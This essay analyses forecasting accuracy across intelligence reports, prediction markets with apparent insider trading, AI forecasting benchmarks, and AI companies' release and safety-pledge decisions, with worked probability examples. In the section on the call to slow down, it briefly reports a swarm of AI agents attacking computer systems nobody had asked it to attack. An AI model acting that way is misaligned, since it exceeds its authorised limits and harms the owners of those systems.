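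The forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent 94 percent of the time, with a Brier score of 0.074. If anything, the analysts were too cautious. When the researchers changed every forecast of 75 percent to 90 and every forecast of 90 percent to 100, with matching changes at the low end, the typical gap between forecasts and observed frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They tested this correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, so it might work less well on new ones.

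The analysts' forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research. But the analysts wrote their own forecasts and could leave out events they had no view on. They also had to defend their forecasts to managers, which Mandel and Barnes think made them more careful.

The experts could not clearly score about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, because the forecasts were too vague or their outcomes too mixed. Including these with partial credit raises the Brier score only to 0.090.

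### Were the analysts mostly predicting no change?

Mandel and Barnes sorted the forecasts by difficulty, importance, time frame and the analyst's experience. They did not record whether the outcome depended on a leader's decision, or whether the analyst was predicting a change. Both of their published examples predict continuity. One was the 10 percent forecast of an offensive war, and the other gave a 90 percent chance that distrust would keep a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance. They also left out conditional forecasts, such as "if X happens, Y is likely", which made up 15 percent of the judgments in the reports. Such forecasts are the natural way to predict what a leader will do when the choice depends on what others do.

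The outcome variance of 0.240 implies that either about 40 or about 60 percent of the forecast events happened. The set could still include many easy forecasts that nothing would change, because a forecast that a president will not be elected counts as an event that happened if the president loses.

Suppose a forecaster covers ten border disputes, one of which leads to an invasion, and gives each a 10 percent chance of invasion. The forecaster writes "10 percent that they will invade" for five disputes, including the one that leads to invasion, and "90 percent that they will not" for the other five. Six of the ten events, as worded, happen.

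| | Canadian analysts | Forecaster who always expects no invasion |
|---|---|---|
| On the right side of 50% | 94% | 90% |
| Outcome variance | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Discrimination | 0.182 | 0.160 |
| Calibration error | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.090 |

The hypothetical forecaster scores nearly as well as the analysts, even though it cannot tell an invader from a bluffer. Its discrimination comes entirely from the wording. The Canadian analysts did not necessarily work this way, but their scores do not rule it out.

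Some evidence suggests that the analysts could also distinguish events that would happen from those that would not. When one event of each kind was paired, they had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 97 percent of the time for forecasts that experts rated easier and 91 percent for harder ones (counting ties as half). In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) then examined a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. The 2,013 forecasts whose wording they could translate into probabilities were again accurate and underconfident.

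The larger set allowed two tests of whether easy topics explained the results. The reports' most authoritative conclusions, known as key judgments, were as accurate as the other forecasts. Forecasts of at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent, which should include the easiest topics, were worse than the rest at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* therefore concludes that easy topics were not the main reason for the analysts' success. However, a forecast of no change can be fairly safe without being 95 percent certain, so these tests do not show how well the analysts predicted leaders' decisions. Someone with access to the original reports could find out by marking whether each forecast concerned a decision and whether it predicted change or continuity.

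Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed the Canadian research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* and found that the verbal forecasts lose much of their accuracy when readers rely on their own interpretations of words such as "likely".

### US intelligence reports and an internal prediction market

In the early 2010s, US intelligence agencies set up a prediction market where several hundred of their staff regularly traded with points instead of money. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports published between October 2012 and May 2014 and posted them on the market as questions. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the implied probabilities. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points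 away from the outcome and the reports' were 42 points away.

The market had later information, since the questions were posted at least 13 days after the reports came out. But its advantage in accuracy was no larger when the delay was longer. When the readers took recent events into account, the reports' average error fell only to 39 points.

Both methods predicted far too many events. Eight of the 24 events that the reports seemed to put at between 60 and 80 percent happened, as did four of the 15 that the market put in that range. The published calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. They also allow a rough comparison between each method and always forecasting that base rate, which is approximate because it treats every forecast in a 20-point band as if it were in the middle.

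| | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence reports | 0.023 | 0.097 | 0.22 |
| Always 18% | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The market's forecasts distinguished events that happened from those that didn't about twice as well as the reports did, mainly because six events had forecasts above 80 percent and all six happened. Overall, the market was barely more accurate than a constant forecast of 18 percent, though nobody knew that rate in advance. Stastny and Lehner thought the questions were unusually hard. Their example of a typical question is whether two groups will have a deadly clash, and an analyst who overestimates each danger can do badly on a set of such questions.

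In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) doubted that the study had measured the reports' accuracy. The five readers had made their own forecasts before reading each report, and those forecasts were strongly correlated with the probabilities they then attributed to the report (0.52, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Mandel argued that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts. He also compared Brier scores, but counted each question once per reader, which makes his figures somewhat higher than those in the table.

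| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reader's own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Reader's interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| Reader's own, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |

The readers, working alone, were about as accurate as the market, and they may have been slightly more accurate than it after reading the reports. The reports may therefore have contained useful analysis even if their forecasts were poor. In 37 cases a reader's forecast moved away from a report's apparent forecast, and in 32 of them it became more accurate. People chose whether to join the market and which questions to trade on, so even a fair comparison would not show that pooling opinions caused the market's accuracy. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way. Some analysts could answer in the seven probability terms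 approved for US intelligence, which researchers would translate into numbers, and others could give numbers directly.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with some of the best human forecasters on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares them with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, the test used, takes some questions from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Several AI systems' overall scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', and one system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on the market questions.

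The superforecasters had last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for the different questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to this in *Not So Fast*. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the test leaves out how forecasters update their forecasts as news arrives. That is a large omission for crises, where much of the skill lies in recognising which news matters.

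ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price, and that 442 had done worse. A system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the market price, without knowing anything else about the event.

Metaculus avoided this problem by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the AI systems. Over 99 questions in early 2026, a team of the best AI systems finished 1.25 points behind a team of ten professionals, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The difference could easily be due to chance. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the AI teams had trailed by 8.9 to 20 points in four earlier tournaments, with the largest gap in the latest, in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every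 AI system in 2026.

In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged the best human forecasters and the best AI systems too close to rank, with people perhaps slightly ahead outside finance. The post discusses a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Their prediction is most plausible when a leader has not yet decided what to do. If the leader has decided and left evidence of the decision, a system that reads thousands of documents might find evidence that people missed.

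None of these comparisons gives a separate score for leaders' decisions. The closest look at such decisions comes from the forecasting company FutureSearch. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues tested AI systems on 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025, many of them about governments. To prevent the systems from finding the answers, the researchers used only models trained on earlier data and let them search only web pages saved before the outcomes were known. Leaked outcomes are a persistent problem in this research, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably work.

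The best single system, which used Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131. The published figures imply that always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.20. A system built by the researchers did better still, with 0.119 on a slightly smaller set of questions. (Some studies use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, such as *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which makes their scores for yes-or-no questions twice as high.)

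Human experts then reviewed 130 questions on which the Claude system had done badly, either in absolute terms or compared with the researchers' system. They found serious errors of judgment in 24. Most of the errors about the world, as opposed to forecasting technique, involved misjudging whether leaders would do what they said or missing what leaders stood to gain.

In one case, Nigeria's university lecturers had begun a two-week warning strike, and their union's president said there would be "no going back" in the next phase. The Claude system gave a new national strike a 72 percent chance. It had information that the union would meet again before deciding and that talks had made progress on five of seven demands, but it treated the threat as a commitment. The researchers' system put the chance at 30 percent, and no strike followed. In the other case, Brazil's lower house had repeatedly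 put off a vote on a recycling and reuse bill. The Claude system gave the bill a 30 percent chance of passing by the end of the year. It did not take into account that Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit and would want an achievement to present. The researchers' system put the chance at 70 percent, and the bill passed 12 days before the summit.

The first mistake was to believe cheap talk, and the second was to extend a base rate after the leaders' incentives had changed. People also make both mistakes. The review can't show how often AI systems make them, because the experts looked mainly at failures and the questions were weighted towards politics. It does suggest that asking what a leader gains by speaking separately from what they gain by acting could improve an AI forecast.

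### How a leak gets into a price

A prediction market sells contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 17 cents implies a probability of about 17 percent. These prices can be very well calibrated. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports that across 1,141 of Hypermind's own markets, probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than one percentage point on average.

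A market also differs from a panel of forecasters because it pays people who already know the answer. An officer who knows a strike is about to begin can buy contracts at 17 cents and make 83 cents on each. On Polymarket, one of the largest platforms, traders' online wallets need not carry their names. A large purchase pushes up the price, and other traders watch for unusual bets and copy them. The price can then reflect a government's decision even if no forecaster worked it out. This applies to secrets more than to mysteries, since nobody can leak a decision the leader has not made.

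In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, the legal scholars Mitts and Ofir describe several cases of suspicious trading. Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, six new Polymarket wallets bought contracts on a strike and together made about $1.2 million. One placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market implied a 17 percent chance of a strike, and made about $553,000. About two months earlier, another account had staked $38,500 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and made roughly $485,000. Its largest trades came hours before the operation became public. Another trader appeared to know in advance about OpenAI's launch of a web browser, so prices may also reflect inside knowledge of company decisions.

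One successful bet is weak evidence of inside knowledge. If the market price is accurate, a bet at 17 cents wins about one time in six, and with many people betting on many events, some will make a fortune by luck. Researchers have to look at many bets to tell whether insiders are common.

### Who decides, and who wins

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defined a long-shot bet as at least $2,500 spent by one wallet within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of the 66,425 such bets, 14 percent won, compared with 51.8 percent of those in military markets.

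They also sorted the political markets by who decides the outcome.

| Who decides | Examples | Long-shot bets | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institution or small group | Military action, interest rates, appointments | 8,658 | 27.6% |
| An individual politician | What a politician says or attends | 422 | 14.7% |
| The public | Elections, approval ratings | 11,438 | 23.5% |

A president's order to attack counts as a group decision here because planners, officers and advisers learn of it. Fewer people know in advance which word a politician will use in a speech, and even the politician may not know. This could explain the low success rate for individual decisions, although that rate is based on only 422 bets.

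Few people can have inside knowledge of an election result, yet 23.5 percent of long-shot bets on public decisions won, partly because the markets had underestimated Donald Trump's chances in 2024. The rate for group decisions was only about four percentage points higher, so the evidence of insider trading across that whole category is modest, and the case for insider trading depends mainly on the military markets.

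Long-shot bets can also win because the price was too low. If traders think a strike has a 20 percent chance and the public evidence supports 50 percent, a careful outsider who buys will win half the time. Traders may have been slow to recognise that governments had become more willing to use force in 2025 and 2026.

The bets are not independent either. When the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, the strike settled three markets on whether it would happen by that Saturday, Sunday or Monday. All 19 long-shot bets that traders had placed in those markets won. Suppose that ten independent events each have a 20 percent chance of happening, and that traders place 100 long-shot bets on each. Even with correct prices and no insiders, there is about a 3 percent chance that at least half of the 1,000 bets win. If the 1,000 bets were independent, this would practically never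 happen.

In military markets, winning long-shot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods before closing. This timing is harder to explain by general mispricing, which should produce winning bets throughout a market's life. However, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted these periods back from when Polymarket settled the market, which can be some time after the event. Some winners may therefore have seen the first reports of an attack and bought before the price adjusted.

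When the researchers excluded every bet made after the June 2025 strike began, the long-shot bets were still concentrated in the hours before it. The United States had used decoy bombers and long-range stealth aircraft, so outsiders had little evidence of the exact timing. Eight wallets made $1.8 million in total. Four of them held almost all their contracts to the end, while most winning traders sold at least some when the price rose. This is good evidence that some people knew about the strike in advance, but the study cannot establish how many of the winning military bets came from insiders.

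### Screening for informed traders

Mitts and Ofir searched more widely, covering over 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of a wallet and a market on five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other traders' bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
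- how consistently the trader bet on one outcome

This flagged 210,718 combinations, of which 69.9 percent won. The researchers estimate the traders' unusual profits at $143 million.

Because profit is one of the five signals, the screen tends to select winners. Suppose 1,000 traders with no inside knowledge bet on coin tosses, and 500 win. If a screen flags 40 percent of the winners and 20 percent of the losers, it will flag 200 winners and 100 losers, a win rate of 67 percent. The real screen may favour winners less strongly, but the win rate of the traders it flags is still not directly comparable with 50 percent or with the average price.

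Mitts and Ofir also shuffled the data to see what chance would produce, and found that the actual result was more than 60 standard deviations higher. This would answer the objection if they repeated the whole screen, including the profit signal, on each shuffled set. If they shuffled only the results of bets they had already flagged, the bias would remain. They acknowledge that some of the patterns may be coincidences and that a winning bet may have been a hedge against a loss elsewhere. They call their $143 million estimate almost certainly too low because the screen ignored small positions and sales, but any lucky outsiders among the flagged traders would inflate it.

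A forecaster would learn more from a screen that used only what was visible when the trader placed the bet, such as the bet's size and the wallet's age. If large bets from new wallets won much more often than their prices implied, other people could treat such bets as a warning.

### Prosecutions and rules up to April 2026

Israel has indicted a civilian and a military reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information to bet on Polymarket. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, said in February 2026 that it had authority to act against insider trading on prediction markets. It also announced its first penalties, which were modest fines for a political candidate and a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast.

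Mitts and Ofir explain why American law fits such cases poorly. The main rules against insider trading cover securities, and a contract on a military strike probably isn't a security. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's anti-fraud rule is narrower in some respects, and the agency had not yet tested it against a prediction-market trader in a contested case. Prosecutors could allege wire fraud, but they might have to show that the secret had commercial value to the government it came from.

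In late March, Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information or on outcomes the trader can influence. These rules are hard to enforce when one person can open several wallets without proving who they are. Kalshi, a federally regulated rival, requires government identification. One bill in Congress would bar federal officials and staff from trading on government decisions when they have inside information. Another, the BETS OFF Act, would ban betting on war, government actions and other events that someone could know about or control.

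A rule that barred insiders but left a market open would still give forecasters a price that combines public evidence, much as a forecasting site does. The BETS OFF Act would leave them with no market price for many of the decisions that are hardest to forecast by other means.

### How much warning a price gives

An insider has good reasons to buy late, because leaders can cancel an operation at the last minute and an early purchase ties up money and may attract attention. In the Iran and Venezuela cases, much of the suspicious buying took place in the final hours, which would have left the embassy in the earlier example little time to evacuate.

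Timing also affects how one should score a market. Suppose a price stays at 17 cents for 30 days, jumps to 90 cents one hour before an attack, and the attack happens. Scored on its last price, the market has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01. Averaged over every hour of the month, its score is about 0.69, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50 percent. Officials who needed a week's warning would have seen only the 17-cent price.

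A low price may also reflect a narrow question. In 56 markets about Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, a "Yes" contract cost an average of 10 cents when the question named a single day, 25 cents when it covered a few days to a week, and 43 cents when it covered a longer period. Someone who knows the date therefore makes more money in the single-day market, but the longer markets are more useful to a forecaster who wants to know whether an attack is coming at all.

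Even a sudden jump in a prediction market's price is ambiguous. Suppose attacks happen on one day in 100, and an unexplained jump comes before half of them but also on 2 percent of other days. A jump is 25 times as likely before an attack, but it raises the probability of one only from 1 percent to about 20 percent. About four out of five alarms would therefore be false. A 20 percent chance might justify moving people into shelters for a few hours, but rarely a costly evacuation. If no jump occurs, the probability falls only to about 0.5 percent, because insiders may have stayed out of the market.

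A government planning an attack can also see the prediction market's price. It could postpone the operation if the price rises, or have someone place a misleading bet. In a thinly traded market, tens of thousands of dollars might move the price, far less than a military operation costs. An attacker's incentive to manipulate prices grows as officials rely on them more for warning.

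## Forecasting the decisions of AI companies

### What a company can build and what it will release

Anyone forecasting whether the public will be able to use a certain kind of AI model by a given date has to predict both what a company will have built and what the company will do with it. Test results have tended to improve with each generation of models, so a forecaster can predict what a company will be able to build by extending the trend. But a few executives decide whether to release a model, sell it only to approved customers, keep it for their own researchers or delay it, and they can change their minds the night before a planned release.

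In *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, Hari (2026) estimated in September 2026 the chance that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would release a model called Mythos to the public by the end of the year. He gave an 85 percent chance that the company would launch another model as capable as Mythos and a 25 percent chance that the public version would carry that name, which multiply to 21 percent. Raising the first estimate to 95 percent would increase the result only to 24 percent, but raising the second to 50 percent would double it, so most of the uncertainty was about which name the company would choose.

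### The scored record

People bet on such launches, so their forecasts can be scored. In the table, the prices for Mythos-class models come from Hari and Octagon AI (2026), and those for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026, come from Miller's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Opus 4.7 Release, Boosts Prediction Market Confidence* (2026) and *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Release* (2026).

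| Question | Time of forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 by 31 May | About a week before release | 38% | Yes | 0.38 |
| Opus 4.7 on 16 April | The day before | 46% | Yes | 0.29 |
| Public Mythos before 1 August | Just before the 9 June announcement | 89% | No | 0.79 |
| Public Mythos before 1 August | Just after it | 7% | No | Under 0.01 |
| Public Mythos before 1 September | Last trade | 5% | No | Under 0.01 |
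| New Mythos-class model before 1 November | Before the 1 September announcement | 89% | Yes | 0.01 |

The worst forecast was partly right, because traders expected a launch but did not foresee its terms. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the Mythos class to the public under the name Claude Fable 5, and kept Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations.

This record has only six prices, all concerning one company, and articles about betting tend to cover large price swings, so the sample may be unrepresentative. Insiders may also have moved some of the prices, as they seem to have done before OpenAI's browser launch. None of these contracts covered whether a company would keep a model for internal use, slow its research or abandon a pledge.

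### The two Mythos decisions

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing the model's ability to hack computer systems. A company might do this because it thinks a model is dangerous, because it wants publicity, or because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone. The restriction alone is weak evidence for any one of these motives.

Outsiders could expect a wider release eventually without knowing Anthropic's motive. A company waiting for working safeguards, enough publicity or more computing power would want to sell a version to the public once it had what it was waiting for. Anthropic also had little time to spare because, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The date was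 much harder to predict, because it depended on how quickly Anthropic could solve problems that outsiders could not see.

A forecaster who believed the stated reason could also have guessed the form of the release. If Anthropic was worried about hacking, it might sell a version with safeguards against it and restrict the version without them. The company later described its September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as the same underlying model with and without safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. But the guess is easier to make in hindsight, and Anthropic could equally have given the Mythos name to the safeguarded version, in which case the traders at 89 percent would have won.

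On 12 June, three days after the launch, a federal export-control directive took both models offline. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and again only Fable was open to the public. Even someone who had read every email at Anthropic could have failed to predict this interruption, because the government made the decision.

By September, Anthropic had launched two numbered Mythos models and opened neither to the public. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Hari used it to put the chance that the next Mythos would be public at one in four. But two launches are a tiny reference class, and the company can change its practice at any time. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release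 of new advanced models.

### The call to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack.

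In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, a forecaster could reasonably have expected some company leader to make a similar call. In the spring, Amodei's call would have been closer to a mystery than a secret, since he writes that he became convinced only in the few months before he made it.

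Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The other two require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. A call for everyone to slow down is close to cheap talk, because a company that makes it loses little if the others refuse. The same applies to the support for the proposal from Sam Altman of OpenAI and from Elon Musk, which Murphy (2026) reported the same day in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

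On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

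Anthropic has since done more than it promised in September. According to Lotz, it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators have started work.

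If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it, which is a substantial sunk cost. But outsiders cannot see when the company had planned to start, so a company whose data centre was running late could describe its delay in the same way. The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. Even a complete halt of 14 days per launch would take up only a sixth of the 12 weeks between Anthropic's two public Fable launches, and researchers can carry on with older models during the wait. Giving the evaluators access is what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would call an instalment cost, because the company has to keep doing it.

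ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. The September call could still have been sincere, because Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast, and a company can slow down compared with its own plans while moving faster than last year. To test whether Anthropic has slowed, outsiders would need to know those plans, or at least have a forecast of its progress made before September.

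### What happened to the pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and the company promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Readers can trace what happened to Anthropic's pledge in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

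| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaces tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a dangerous level |
| May 2025 | No longer requires its stricter security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Drops the unconditional promise to pause |
| April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it |
| July 2026 | Lets the company show unredacted risk reports to as few as 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

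Anthropic argued in February that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company did not weaken its existing safeguards.

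In its remaining pledge, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is taking strong precautions and Anthropic has not yet matched them. "Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. Outsiders know even less, so they could rarely show that it had broken the promise.

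Anthropic revised the policy before reaching the levels at which a pause seemed most likely. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 gave an 80 percent chance that a model would reach such a level before the safeguards were ready, and a 90 percent chance that Anthropic would then follow the policy. That implies a 72 percent chance of a pause. If there was a 50 percent chance that the company would rewrite the policy first, the forecast should have been 36 percent. A company is most likely to change a pledge when the pledge is about to constrain it, so the current wording is a poor guide to what the company will do years later.

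### What breaking it cost

Anthropic says it always intended its Responsible Scaling Policy to change, but others saw a broken promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

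Breaking the pledge did Anthropic no obvious commercial harm. By September, Karpf (2026) was describing the company in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row, and in November it sold shares to the public. It might have done even better if it had kept the pledge, but probably not by much. The broken pledge may hurt recruitment more. Amodei writes that many people joined because of some responsible practice, and they have more reason than most customers to care about a broken promise.

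If breaking a pledge has few consequences, the next pledge is weaker evidence of what a company will do, just as an indicator of invasion is weaker evidence when states that are bluffing also display it. Suppose 30 percent of companies would keep a promise to pause, and all of them make one. If 90 percent of the other companies make the same promise, then a company's promise raises the probability that it will pause from 30 percent to only 32 percent.

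### Making false statements more expensive

A company considering a lie has to weigh the gain against the penalty and the chance of exposure. If hiding a safety problem would save it $10 million and exposure would cost $100 million, lying pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10 percent.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed the registration statement for its share sale by late October. Investors can sue over important false statements in such a document, so its account of past revenue or known incidents deserves more trust than a blog post. The risk of a lawsuit is a weaker reason to trust the plans it describes, because a company that sincerely intended to slow down and later changed its mind has not lied.

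California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice call for leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic addresses these requirements in documents separate from its voluntary policy. A forecaster should therefore check which document contains a promise, because a company may be freer to abandon one that no law required it to publish. Companies can also change a required framework, but those changes are public.

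Outside audits raise the chance of exposure. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's own risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators who work inside the company could notice what the reports leave out. Anthropic's policy also allows external reviewers of its risk reports to publish their concerns, except for confidential details. Its roughly annual compliance review is less demanding because it checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

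Employees can expose a false statement too, and as with invasion plans, a leak becomes more likely as more people read the unredacted report. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches and not to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The July letter does less to expose false statements, because it asks the government for help and makes no claims about what any company has done. Signing it was also fairly safe for junior staff once senior colleagues had signed.

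### Racing against a rival one cannot see

Amodei's essays and Anthropic's policy both make the company's choices depend on what its rivals do. A model with two companies shows why beliefs about rivals matter. The companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each can hurry or be careful. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a company that hurries against a careful rival wins 80 percent of the time. Each company that hurries has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows a company's average payoff.

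| Company's choice | Loser gets 0, rival careful | Loser gets 0, rival hurries | Loser gets 50, rival careful | Loser gets 50, rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 12 | 75 | 36 |
| Hurry | 48 | 18 | 54 | 27 |

When the loser gets nothing, a company does best by copying its rival. If it cannot tell what the rival will do, it should hurry if it thinks the rival is more than 25 percent likely to be hurrying. Two companies that would both prefer to be careful can end up racing because neither trusts the other. When the loser still gets 50, each should be careful whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also varies the size of the winner's advantage, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium.

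More openness about progress does not always make a race safer, because learning a rival's position can make a company either more or less careful. Suppose a company values only winning without a disaster, and that if it is careful it wins 90 percent of the time against a distant rival and 40 percent against a close one. Hurrying raises these chances to 95 and 70 percent but brings a 20 percent risk of disaster, so its chances of winning without a disaster are 76 and 56 percent. The company should therefore hurry only if the rival is close. If it cannot see the rival's position, it should hurry when it thinks the chance of a close rival is above 47 percent. If that chance is 60 percent, it always hurries, and showing it the rival's position would make it careful in 40 percent of races. If the chance is 40 percent, it never hurries, and the same information would make it hurry in 40 percent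 of races.

This is one reason modellers consider what each competitor knows. A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), compares teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines the delay between when a company develops a capability and when the public can see it. The longer the delay, the more a company gains by secretly breaking an agreement to slow down. If it progresses 50 percent faster than its rival, two months of secrecy give it a lead worth one month of normal progress, and six months give it three. Evaluators inside each company could shorten this delay if they were allowed to tell the other companies about a breach.

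Experiments suggest that the trailing company may be the most likely to take risks with safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end, and those who fell behind took more risks. In the version used by *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and the leader at the end wins 100, so one extra unsafe choice can decide who gets the whole prize. That paper also finds that AI language models play the game in more extreme ways than people do, which is a reason not to rely on them to simulate a rival company.

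In these experiments, only a winner can suffer a setback from its own risky choices, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes a disaster that harms everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes a shared disaster, but lets safety improve as researchers have more time. It describes a "Saviour's Trap" that can arise when competitors invest different amounts in safety. A company that considers itself more careful than its competitors has an additional reason to win, even if it has to hurry. To predict a company's choice, a forecaster needs to know which of these assumptions its leaders believe, but those beliefs are private.

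### Sincere concern or commercial advantage

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Slowing every company down would help the leader stay ahead, and rules that are expensive to follow could keep out smaller competitors. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

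A worried leader might have written the same sentence to persuade rivals to agree. Anthropic's lead alone also doesn't easily explain the support from Altman and Musk, since a slowdown that froze the ranking would hurt companies trying to catch up. Their companies could still benefit from rules that burdened newcomers, or from seeming responsible without giving anything up. A public call for regulation is likely under either motive, so it is weak evidence for either.

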